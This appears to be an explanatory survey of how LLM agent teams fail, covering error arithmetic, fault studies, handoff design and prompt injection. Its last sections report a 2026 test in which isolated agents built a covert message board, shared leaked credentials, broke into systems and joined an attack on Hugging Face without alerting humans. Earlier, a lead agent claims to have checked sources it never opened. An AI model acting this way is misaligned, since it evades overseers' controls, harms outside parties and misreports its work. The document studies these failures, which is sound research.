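Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under a coordinator. The 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, and a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

The paper has a separate measure for failed tasks:

task-level error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

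Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio calculated from their average success rates is 1.18 for independent agents, which succeeded 37.0% of the time, and 1.01 for teams with a coordinator.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are based on the tokens in the agents' execution traces. Kim and colleagues describe them as estimates of how much extra work results from coordination failures, but don't give a formula. The estimate is also hard to interpret for independent agents, which don't coordinate and for which the paper records no coordination failures. In the regression, it didn't significantly predict performance (p = 0.658).

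The paper's counts of particular errors are easier to interpret:

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent agents | Equals | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% |

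A coordinator reduced errors most, but peer agents achieved much of the same reduction by reading one another's work. The hybrid structure did worse on numerical errors, at 26.4%, and had misunderstandings 12.4% of the time. The independent agents could not correct errors because software only joined their outputs. Their results are therefore little evidence about voting on independent answers, which has matched debate elsewhere.

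### How errors add up over five subtasks

A simple calculation shows why checking can matter so much. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers a task with n subtasks, each of which goes wrong with probability p. If the final result fails whenever any subtask is wrong, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose there are five subtasks and each is wrong 5% of the time. All five are right in 0.95^5 = 77.4% of runs, so 22.6% of runs fail. If a coordinator catches and fixes a share d of the errors, the probability becomes

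1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

A coordinator that catches three out of four errors lowers each subtask's error rate from 5% to 1.25% and the share of failed runs to 6.1%.

That result depends on a generous picture of the coordinator. It never damages correct work and never sends out a bad brief. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions:

| What happens | Runs that fail |
|---|---|
| No agent checks the work | 22.6% |
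| A coordinator catches three errors in four | 6.1% |
| It catches only one error in four | 17.4% |
| It catches three in four but spoils 1% of correct results | 10.5% |
| It catches three in four, but in 2% of runs its brief misleads all five subagents | 8.0% |
| No agent checks, but three agents do each subtask and software keeps the majority answer | 3.6% |

The setup in the last row does no checking and still beats the coordinator, though it takes 15 pieces of work instead of five. The formula also applies to checkers that aren't coordinators, so a peer agent that caught three in four errors would have the same effect.

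All but one of these rows assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one subtask doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Errors aren't independent when subagents run the same model, read the same false source or follow the same bad brief. In the extreme case, all five subtasks are either right together or wrong together. Only 5% of runs then fail, instead of 22.6%, but comparing or repeating the work doesn't reveal the mistake, as with the five chair quotes that all left out delivery.

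Subagents' errors are also not independent when one subtask builds on another. If one subagent gets a company's revenue wrong, the subagent that calculates the company's profit margin will probably be wrong too.

The formula is another reason not to read 17.2 as a multiple of failures. Without checking, the failure rate for n subtasks can be at most n times the error rate of one subtask. Here it is 22.6 / 5, or about 4.5 times. A factor of 17.2 would take at least 18 subtasks. Banu treats Kim and colleagues' numbers as agreeing with the formula only in direction, since a team with a coordinator does better than independent agents in both.

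### One faulty agent

In an earlier paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when one agent keeps making mistakes. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in six existing systems, on coding, maths, translation and judging text. They introduced errors either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes directly into its messages.

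Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones, where agents work in a chain. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of adding errors. The models are old, but the experiment is still useful because its design shows how easily the effects of other factors can be attributed to structure.

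One of the two hierarchical systems has a judge and two debaters that answer the same question. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has a complete answer from the other. In Camel, one of the flat systems, an assistant writes the answer and a user agent asks for improvements. If the assistant is faulty, no other agent has written an answer. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' robustness to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same work. A flat system that produced several answers might have been just as robust.

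The choice of faulty agent also helped the hierarchical systems, because in the main comparison it was always an agent that did the work, never the judge. In a separate coding test on MetaGPT, a faulty product manager reduced the score to 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty programmer. Mistakes by the agent that hands out work did more damage, as expected from the arithmetic for a bad brief.

The clearest evidence for checking comes from one of the linear systems, in which an analyst, a programmer and a tester work in sequence. These are its coding scores when Huang and colleagues rewrote the programmer's instructions:

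| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 |
| Faulty programmer | 43.3 |
| Faulty programmer, and agents told to challenge what they receive | 70.7 |
| Faulty programmer, and an inspector that corrects messages | 74.4 |
| Faulty programmer, with both protections | 75.0 |

Both protections together recovered 96.4% of the performance lost by the chain, the weakest structure in the comparison, while keeping it a chain. Telling agents to challenge one another recovered 83% on its own, without adding an agent or a link.

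Logic errors in a program did more harm than syntax errors, which are easier for agents to notice and therefore correct. In some tests, adding an obvious error improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction and the programmer agent fixed an older mistake at the same time.

### Lost and damaged messages

A message can also go wrong in transit, even when the agent that sent it did its work correctly. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by running 100 web, software and office tasks on three recent open-weight models and deliberately losing messages, delaying them, replacing them with old ones, removing part of their content or changing their meaning.

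When a fault occurred, the flat system still completed 53.0% of its runs. The sequential system completed 3.3% and the hierarchical system 3.2%. This reverses Huang and colleagues' ranking of flat and hierarchical systems, but the diagrams explain most of the difference:

```
Sequential:     Planner → Worker → Verifier → Decider

Flat:           Planner → Worker → Verifier → Decider
                             └───────────────────↑

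Hierarchical:   Supervisor ⇄ Worker
```

The "flat" system is the sequential one with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision. The software copies that evidence before the fault occurs, so the deciding agent still has the evidence if the message to the verifier disappears. In the hierarchical system, the supervisor has only one worker and one route for the evidence.

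Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment also affected the handover of evidence, where this link helps, while the sixth affected the earlier request for work. When evidence went missing at the handover, the flat system's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than either rival's. The difference was under 0.7 points when faults occurred earlier, before the extra link had anything to carry. The flat system's overall advantage would probably be much smaller if faults were spread evenly over all the messages.

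The success rates also depend on strict scoring. Some tasks count as completed only if the expected evidence supports the answer. In one run, the final answer was correct but the message had lost three required pieces of evidence, so the run counted as a failure.

What happens after a fault can matter as much as the structure. In one group of website administration tasks, the worker consulted a table repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs of these tasks in which an observation went missing. The workflow later received another table in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that didn't receive another table failed.

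A coordinator could create such second chances by repeating a request. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues added software that resends missing messages and ignores duplicates. Success rose from 0% to 100% for the lost and duplicated messages they tested. The low score for hierarchical systems therefore applies to a supervisor that doesn't recover lost evidence, and we can infer little from it about one that can assign the work again.

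### Failures that nobody notices

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues with no immediate sign of trouble. Lost messages tend to stop the work or visibly delay it. But a message missing part of its content can still look complete, and 76.2% of the failures from such messages were silent.

In the supplier-payment example, the Reader might report that a supplier has a new account and warn that nobody has confirmed it. If only the warning is lost, the Reviewer still receives a clear, well-formed sentence and may approve the payment, whereas if the whole message is lost, it has nothing to approve.

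Silent failures made up 51.6% of the flat system's failures, compared with 18.6% for the sequential system. That doesn't mean the flat system produced more of them. The same rates, per 1,000 runs with a fault, look like this:

| System | Failed runs | Silent failures | Failures with a visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 946 | 176 | 770 |
| Flat | 321 | 166 | 155 |

The extra link removed most of the visible failures but almost none of the silent ones. This is still an improvement for the company, but employees who rely on error messages would now miss about half of the remaining failures.

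Checking the content of messages helps with some errors that adding an extra route doesn't fix. In the smaller experiment, software compared the evidence with what the task required and fetched it again if something was missing or inconsistent. This raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages, and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence attached to the wrong item.

Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy is undamaged. When Zhou and colleagues damaged both the original handover and the recovery messages, the sequential system failed all 18 runs, while the flat system completed all 18 because it had an extra link. When they damaged that link too, both systems failed every run.

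Changing the model helped much less than changing the structure, since even a more capable model can't use evidence it never receives. On a matched set of faulty runs, switching to another of the three models rescued 0.2–4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3–27.0%.

### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once each study's fault is set beside what its most successful design had available:

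| Study | What went wrong | What the best design had |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes | No single best design, but coordinators and equals could compare work and independent agents couldn't |
| Huang and colleagues | One worker made repeated errors | Several answers to the same problem |
| Zhou and colleagues | A message was lost or damaged | A second route for the same evidence |

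Sending the same answer by a second route can protect against a faulty connection, but it doesn't help if the worker misread its source, as with the Reader's miscopied account number. A second worker who reads the source separately could disagree with the first, which would give the decider a reason to check again. The decider might still receive neither answer if both workers send them through the same faulty connection.

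The word "hierarchical" is therefore a poor guide to reliability, because it covers both a judge with two complete answers and a supervisor with one worker and no way to recover lost evidence. "Flat" is also broad, covering a debate among equals, an assistant with one critic, and a chain with a shortcut.

Layout itself may still have an effect. An agent that sees all the work could find contradictions more easily, and Kim and colleagues' coordinators did have the lowest rates of contradiction and missing information. But they also had the job of checking, so the results can't separate the effect of their position in the graph from that of their instructions.

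None of these faults represents an attacker who chooses the most damaging message and aims it at an agent that can act on it. A random fault may miss the most important link, which an attacker would look for.

### An experiment to separate layout, checking and redundancy

A better experiment would vary three features of the same system independently:

- The layout would be a chain, a coordinator with subagents, or a group of equals.
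- Either one agent would check the work against the user's original request, with the power to reject it, or no agent would.
- Each subtask would have one worker, one worker whose evidence travels by two routes, or two workers who do it separately.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 designs. Researchers would test each design under five conditions: no fault, a worker's mistake, a lost message, an altered message and a bad plan. With 100 tasks and three repeats, the total is 18 × 5 × 100 × 3 = 27,000 runs per model. Zhou and colleagues ran more than 29,000 across three models, so the experiment would be large but feasible.

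Every design, including a single agent and a vote over independent answers, would get the same total number of tokens, counting those used for checking and repeated work. Software would choose at random which message to damage, so that no design had its spare route where most of the faults occurred. The researchers would record silent failures separately from visible ones.

The existing evidence suggests what they would find:

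| Fault | Second route | Second worker | Check against the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker makes a mistake | No help | Helps if the other worker gets it right | Helps if the mistake is detectable |
| A message disappears | Helps if the other route still works | Helps if the other worker's message arrives | Helps only if the agent can ask again |
| A message changes in transit | Helps if an agent compares the copies | Helps if an agent compares the answers | Helps if the change is detectable |
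| The plan is wrong | No help | No help if both workers follow it | Helps |

A coordinator's advantage isn't due to layout if it disappears when a group of equals has the same checks and the same number of workers. If the advantage remains, it may come from having all the results in one agent's context. Researchers could test this by letting one of the equals see all the results, without the power to direct the others, and checking whether it catches as many errors as the coordinator.

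## What each agent needs to see of the others' work

An agent that receives everyone's results may still not know how the others reached them. The topology doesn't determine how much of its trajectory each agent should pass on. An agent could send a single sentence or every message, tool call and result so far.

### Full traces or separate contexts

Walden Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), an essay for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presents the best-known case for sharing almost everything. His example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A coordinator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The background subagent misreads its brief and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Another agent then has to combine the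 two.

Copying the user's request into both briefs may not be enough, because real tasks involve long conversations and many tool calls, and any detail could change how a subagent should interpret its part. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces, his term for trajectories. But two subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may clash in style. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". A subagent that draws a pipe has chosen a visual style, even if it never mentions one. In 2025 he preferred a single agent that does everything in sequence. For very long tasks, he added a model to compress the history into key events and decisions, though he called this compression hard to get right.

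Supporters of separate contexts want to keep the main agent focused and run several searches at once. Anthropic says isolation works best when a subtask generates more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when it's clear in advance what information to extract. The two companies disagreed less than Yan's title suggests. A day after his essay, Anthropic wrote in its account of its research system that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context.

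Both have since moved towards the middle. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition uses several agents on one task but usually lets only one write code, while the others search, review or advise. Cognition also has a manager agent that splits larger jobs among child agents, which took more work than the company expected. Managers wrote overly prescriptive briefs about code they didn't know well, and assumed that the child agents could see what the managers had seen. The child agents didn't share discoveries with one another by default.

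Anthropic now offers both kinds of context in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent starts with a brief and usually the project's standing instructions, but sees neither the conversation nor the files the main agent has read. A fork inherits the whole conversation. In either case, only the final result goes back to the main agent. Anthropic suggests a fork when an ordinary subagent would need too much background.

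Both companies are describing experience with products they sell, without a controlled comparison of full traces and summaries.

### One brief, two readings

Suppose a coordinator at the company that pays its suppliers sends two subagents the same brief: "Deal with this supplier's September invoices. One of you prepares the payments and the other updates the ledger." The payments subagent assumes that "September invoices" means invoices due in September, while the ledger subagent assumes it means invoices issued in September.

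| Invoice | Issued | Due | Amount | Payments subagent | Ledger subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 28 August | 27 September | $600 | Prepares the payment | Leaves it as unpaid |
| 102 | 10 September | 10 October | $1,900 | Leaves it for October | Marks it as paid |

The ledger now shows invoice 101 as unpaid, so the company could pay it twice. It shows invoice 102 as paid, so the supplier may never get its money. Both subagents report that they have dealt with the September invoices, and a coordinator that reads only these reports has no reason to suspect a problem.

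The missing decision is "September invoices are those due in September." If the user said this earlier in the conversation, it was in the coordinator's trajectory, and either a full trace or a better brief would have passed it on.

If nobody had settled the question, the subagents would not have found the answer even by reading the coordinator's whole trajectory. Each would have made its own decision, and the other would have needed to know about it before acting on a different one. To avoid a conflict, the subagents could work in sequence, post their assumptions on a shared board, or ask the coordinator to choose. A list of decisions is much shorter than a full trajectory, so it is practical to share even when the rest of the trajectory isn't.

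### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures like this one into a taxonomy called MAST. They developed it from a close analysis of 150 trajectories, and Cemri and colleagues then released more than 1,600 labelled trajectories from seven frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
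| System design | 5 | An agent disobeys its task or role, or has no clear condition for stopping |
| Misalignment between agents | 6 | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input, or doesn't ask for clarification |
| Checking the task | 3 | An agent stops too early, checks too little, or approves a wrong result |

The invoice subagents failed to ask for clarification. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes another failure, in a software team building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the tests passed the next review. The tester had access to the request in a shared message pool, so sending it more of the trajectory wouldn't obviously have helped. Wider sharing can supply information that was withheld, but it doesn't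 fix the problem when an agent ignores input it receives.

Cemri and colleagues studied models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The reported share of failures in each mode also differs between the latest revision of MAST and earlier drafts, so *Maat* (2026), which proposes rule-based checks on agents' work, leaves these shares out. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and found that approving a wrong result was the failure mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

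Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agents worked for different people or organisations and held documents that the others couldn't open. Several of their 20 failure modes involve information that got lost or changed between agents:

- A lead agent reported that documents were "not provided" when an agent it had never contacted held them.
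- Agents changed limits while delegating, such as a maximum price or a required approval.
- Agents asked others to analyse files that only the asking agent had. Some recipients pointed this out, but others answered from assumptions.
- Final records lost the link between an action and the instruction that authorised it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes reran calculations. One lead agent accepted website quotations from another agent and filed its report with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any pages.

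Much of the labelling was automatic, so it could have missed some checks. Shekkizhar and colleagues also say their claims are about which failures occur, not how often. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that agents will check a source just because they can open it.

### Why a reviewer can't work from a summary

Suppose the Reviewer in the payment company receives only the sentence "An employee confirmed the new account by phone." The employee may have called the number the company already had for the supplier, which would be good evidence. But the employee may instead have called the number in the email that announced the change, and that call could have reached the thief.

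Call the two trajectories t₁ and t₂, and write s(t) for the summary of a trajectory and r for the Reviewer's verdict. Both trajectories produce the same summary, so

r(s(t₁)) = r(s(t₂))

Even a careful Reviewer with a better model has to approve both payments or reject both, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. To tell the two cases apart, the Reviewer needs the record of the call or a way to look it up.

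Cognition's experience, however, seems to favor sharing less. Yan reports that its review agent works best when it shares no context with Devin, the agent that wrote the code. He says this gives the reviewer a much shorter context, which helps because models tend to make worse decisions as their contexts grow. The reviewer can also question an unsafe instruction from the user that Devin simply followed. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe, but Yan gives no figures for reviewers that do share context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

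But Cognition's reviewer works from the code itself, without a summary or other account from the coding agent. It sees every changed line and can open the rest of the code. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

This second step also addresses Anthropic's objection to having different agents write and check code. A reviewer without the writer's history can spot a strange choice but can't tell whether it was deliberate. One solution is to let the reviewer form a first opinion from the work and the user's request, then show it the writer's decisions.

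### What to show each role

The published advice covers only some of the roles in a team. In the two tables below, an asterisk marks the author's inference.

| Role | Goal and constraints | Decisions already made | Evidence and its source | Effects already caused | Open commitments | Whose authority applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | In full | All | Main findings, with sources* | All* | All* | Limits on what it can plan* |
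| Worker | In full | All that affect its part | What its part requires* | Any it could repeat or undo* | Its own* | Limits on its tools* |
| Reviewer | In full, from the user | After a first reading* | In full | Those it has to check* | Those the work should meet* | Who set the criteria* |
| Acting agent | Those that limit the action* | The approved action* | Checked facts, with references* | All related ones* | Any condition not yet met* | In full, with an expiry date* |
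| Final aggregator | In full | All | All findings and failed searches* | All* | All* | Who may read the result* |
| Later investigator | In full* | All, with times* | In full* | All* | All* | Who approved what, and when* |

The entries on decisions follow from Yan's argument that every action should take account of all relevant decisions elsewhere in the system. jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), an account of Cognition's views, adds that the final agent should see everything from all the earlier ones. With the invoices, an aggregator that had both lists would have noticed that they didn't match.

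The acting agent needs to know which actions have already taken effect so that it doesn't repeat them. If the Payer's connection fails just after it sends $1,900, it must not try again until it has found out whether the money left. Approvals need an expiry date because Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents acting on approvals that had lapsed. Proving that the Payer has authority at the moment of payment is a separate problem.

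| Role | Better not shown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Logs and search results that it won't use | They crowd its context |
| Worker | Private material for other parts of the task* | It could leak into the worker's messages* |
| Reviewer | The writer's reasoning, until after a first reading* | The reviewer could adopt the writer's assumptions* |
| Acting agent | Text from strangers, such as the supplier's email* | It could contain a prompt injection* |
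| Final aggregator | Claims that an agent has withdrawn, unless marked as such* | It could repeat them* |
| Later investigator | Private data unrelated to the failure* | Nobody needs it to find the cause* |

A Payer that can't see the email can't check whether it looks suspicious, so another agent, an employee or ordinary software has to check it first.

### Four ways to hand over work

Suppose the Reader has used 12,000 tokens on an email thread, the supplier's contract and a database search. It now has to inform the Planner, the Reviewer and the Payer. It could send its full trace, or a summary: "The supplier has a new account ending in 47. Pay $1,900 by Friday." It could also fill in a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields:

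```
goal:         pay the supplier $1,900 by Friday
constraints:  use only an account that an employee has confirmed
decisions:    none yet on which account to use
evidence:     new account ends in 47 (today's email, unconfirmed)
              account on file ends in 12 (supplier database)
effects:      none
open:         an employee must phone the supplier
authority:    finance manager, for payments up to $5,000
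```

The fourth option adds references to the form, so that a recipient can retrieve the email or the database record if it needs them. With rough token counts, the four options compare like this:

| Method | Tokens each agent receives | Total for three agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 12,000 | 36,000 | Important details are hard to find, and the stranger's email reaches the Payer |
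| Summary | 20 | 60 | It leaves out that nobody has confirmed the account |
| Structured handoff | 120 | 360 | It leaves out anything that has no field |
| Structured handoff with retrieval | 120 | 1,260, if the Reviewer opens 900 tokens of sources | An agent has to decide to look |

The gap widens as the agents work, because a model processes its whole context on every turn. Over ten turns each, the three copies of the full trace add 360,000 tokens of input. Software can store and reuse some of this computation, which Anthropic says makes a fork cheaper than a fresh subagent when both would need the same context. However, the text still takes up space in the context.

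Sending a full trace makes the most sense when the sender can't judge what the receiver needs. Cognition tried letting a small, cheap model consult a stronger one on difficult problems. The small model didn't reliably ask the right questions or pick out the details that mattered, so Yan recommends giving the stronger model a copy of the whole context and a broad question such as "what should I do?" A full trace still lacks anything the sender never looked at. If an important file is missing, the stronger model should tell the smaller one to read it and ask again, but by default the stronger model often guesses instead.

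When handoffs are structured, software can do some of the checking. *Maat* describes rules that reject a handoff with an empty required field, or flag one that names a different entity from the previous handoff. The paper links these rules to MAST's failure modes for withheld and ignored information, but doesn't claim they fully solve either problem. A rule can confirm that every piece of evidence lists a source, but it is harder to check whether the source supports the claim.

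Retrieval helps only if agents open the sources, and the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs didn't recheck one another's facts. For important claims, software can retrieve the sources instead. For example, whenever a payment uses a new account, the software could automatically attach the supplier's existing record to the Reviewer's context. Zhou and colleagues' recovery software similarly fetched missing evidence without waiting for an agent to ask.

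### Finding what caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* lists several attempts to automate it. Who&When is a collection of failure logs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and step. A2P guides a model through counterfactual reasoning, asking whether the run would have succeeded if one step had been different. AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on runs that its developers had replayed with changes or deliberately broken.

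A counterfactual test can point to more than one cause. In the invoice example, a clearer brief from the coordinator would have prevented the failure. So would a different reading by the ledger subagent, or a question from either subagent. An investigator could reasonably blame any of the three agents, although the brief is the easiest thing to fix.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* tests whether knowing the topology helps with a simpler task, naming the type of failure. Its system, MAScope, works in two stages:

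1. One model reads a trajectory and works out which of four topologies the agents used: layered, centralized, decentralized or a shared message pool.
2. A second model, the judge, receives the trajectory, the topology, a description of how that topology tends to fail, and the rate of each failure mode in 400 separate runs. It then marks which of the 14 MAST modes occurred.

The first stage identified the topology correctly in 93.8% of 851 ordinary runs. Its accuracy fell to 76.5% on 408 runs in which all four topologies used the same underlying software, which removed clues such as role names.

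The paper scores the judge with macro-F1. For each failure mode, F1 combines precision P, the share of the judge's positive labels that are right, with recall R, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.55. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all 14 modes, so rare failures count as much as common ones.

| Test runs | Judge | Without topology | With the correct topology |
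|---|---|---|---|
| 851 ordinary runs | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 ordinary runs | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 runs with deliberate faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 runs with deliberate faults | GPT-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

On the ordinary runs, gpt-mini still scored 0.346 when it used the topology from the first stage. That was close to GPT-5.4's score without the topology, and 1,000 runs of the same system were projected to cost 6% as much.

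However, the graph may not be the reason gpt-mini's score doubled. The ordinary runs come from three frameworks with one topology each, so telling the judge the topology and its usual failures also tells it how that framework usually fails. On the runs with deliberate faults, which use a wider range of systems, the gain was only 0.017. Even the best score, 0.399, is too low for a company to rely on the diagnosis without reading the trajectory, and the diagnosis doesn't identify the agent or step at fault.

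People investigating a failure also need the full record. Users of Anthropic's research system complained that agents missed obvious information, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the final answers whether the cause was a bad search, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. It could diagnose these failures only after it began recording full traces. Cognition (2026) has built prototype tools that use traces attached to code to show whether a person or an AI wrote it, and to give reviewers the history behind a change.

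### The cost of sharing widely

Sharing full traces is easiest when all the agents work for the same organisation. A law firm's agent can't send privileged documents to another firm, and a buyer's agent shouldn't tell a seller the most the buyer would pay.

Agents often share too much. Shekkizhar and colleagues found them pasting whole files into messages when a single fact would have been enough. One file contained private contact keys alongside a customer's consent record. Buyers' agents routinely revealed their spending policies to sellers. In a dispute over a service outage, the two sides filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had revealed the cause of the outage, which its instructions prohibited.

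One remedy is for an agent to send only its conclusion, such as "This customer has agreed to contact by email", without the customer's file. The other agent then can't check the claim, so privacy conflicts with review. Trusted software could open the file and return only a yes or no, which would let the Reviewer check the consent without seeing the contact keys.

Inside one company, the main danger of sharing a full trace is that it can carry hostile text. A prompt injection in a supplier's email might reach only the Reader if the Reader passes on structured facts, but a full trace also exposes the Payer to it. A summary protects only partly, because the Reader could repeat the instruction in its own words. Claude Code scans subagents' reports for text that imitates its own system messages and flags mentions of permission settings. Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether text is malicious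 and can't replace limits on what a subagent can reach.

Logs for investigators have the same drawback, since a complete record gathers everyone's private data in one place. In its research system, Anthropic monitors patterns in agents' decisions and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations. Deleting old records also reduces the risk, but it limits how far back an investigator can look. Claude Code deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default. If the company paid a thief on 1 October and the real supplier complained in mid-November, the Reader's transcript would already be gone.

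## Whether agents keep to the channels they are given

Decisions about what each agent should see assume that agents communicate only through the channels they are given. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

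METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents communicated. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also published the report.

### A blackboard without a designer

The agents all downloaded software packages from one internal server, which didn't keep different users' activity separate. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the server to post a request for help. Other agents noticed and began posting there too. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

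The adjacency matrix for OpenAI's design would contain only zeros. With the server as a blackboard, 1,200 agents have 2,400 links, which allow up to 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 sender-receiver pairs. The actual number of pairs was lower because the agents didn't all run at the same time. But messages stayed on the server, so agents could also read those left by agents whose runs had already ended.

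Requests for help were very common on the first evening, but agents sharing information and ideas soon dominated the board. METR sorted the messages automatically, with these totals up to 13 July:

| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

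Agents addressed 24,778 messages to particular colleagues, although anyone on the board could read them. Reading the board soon became burdensome, and by the evening of 9 July, a list of its entries alone took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox for messages to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same, apparently independently, and the practice spread. The mailboxes are an emergent protocol, a convention that agents develop during a run without a designer specifying it.

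### A hierarchy without an appointed coordinator

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it began assigning work to other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over.

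Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. In 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

Nobody at OpenAI had given the coordinator authority over the other agents, but some treated its assignments as orders. The coordinator had certain agents recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The volunteer reasoned that the result would help many others, and apparently went ahead. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in collaboration might explain such behaviour, but METR didn't investigate this.

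The agents also developed conventions for managing shared resources, using words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to it. It announced a countdown and restored the file when no agent vetoed the plan. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent and agreed to leave the file alone.

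The conventions didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A different agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and it obeyed when another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. However, the agent that asked was already working from a system that the agents had broken into, so the veto prevented only one action within a much larger breach.

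On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

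### A credential posted as a message

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. METR mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14 in its technical report on the incident.

Once an agent posts a credential, any reader that can reach the service can use it, not just the agent that posted it. OpenAI describes one agent that took a different Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent gained the means to act by reading a message. Neither the links in a topology nor a list of the tools the designer gave the agent would have shown the change.

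Agents could also use the board to pass access to agents in later tests. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used it to regain administrator access.

The attack grew quickly on 11 July, after one agent discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another shared a working copy. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, with several reasons allowed for each. It labelled 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored and 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. Shared discoveries therefore seem to have drawn in more agents than orders did.

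Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part for that reason. METR found no agent that alerted a human and at most six that considered doing so.

### How much the coordination helped

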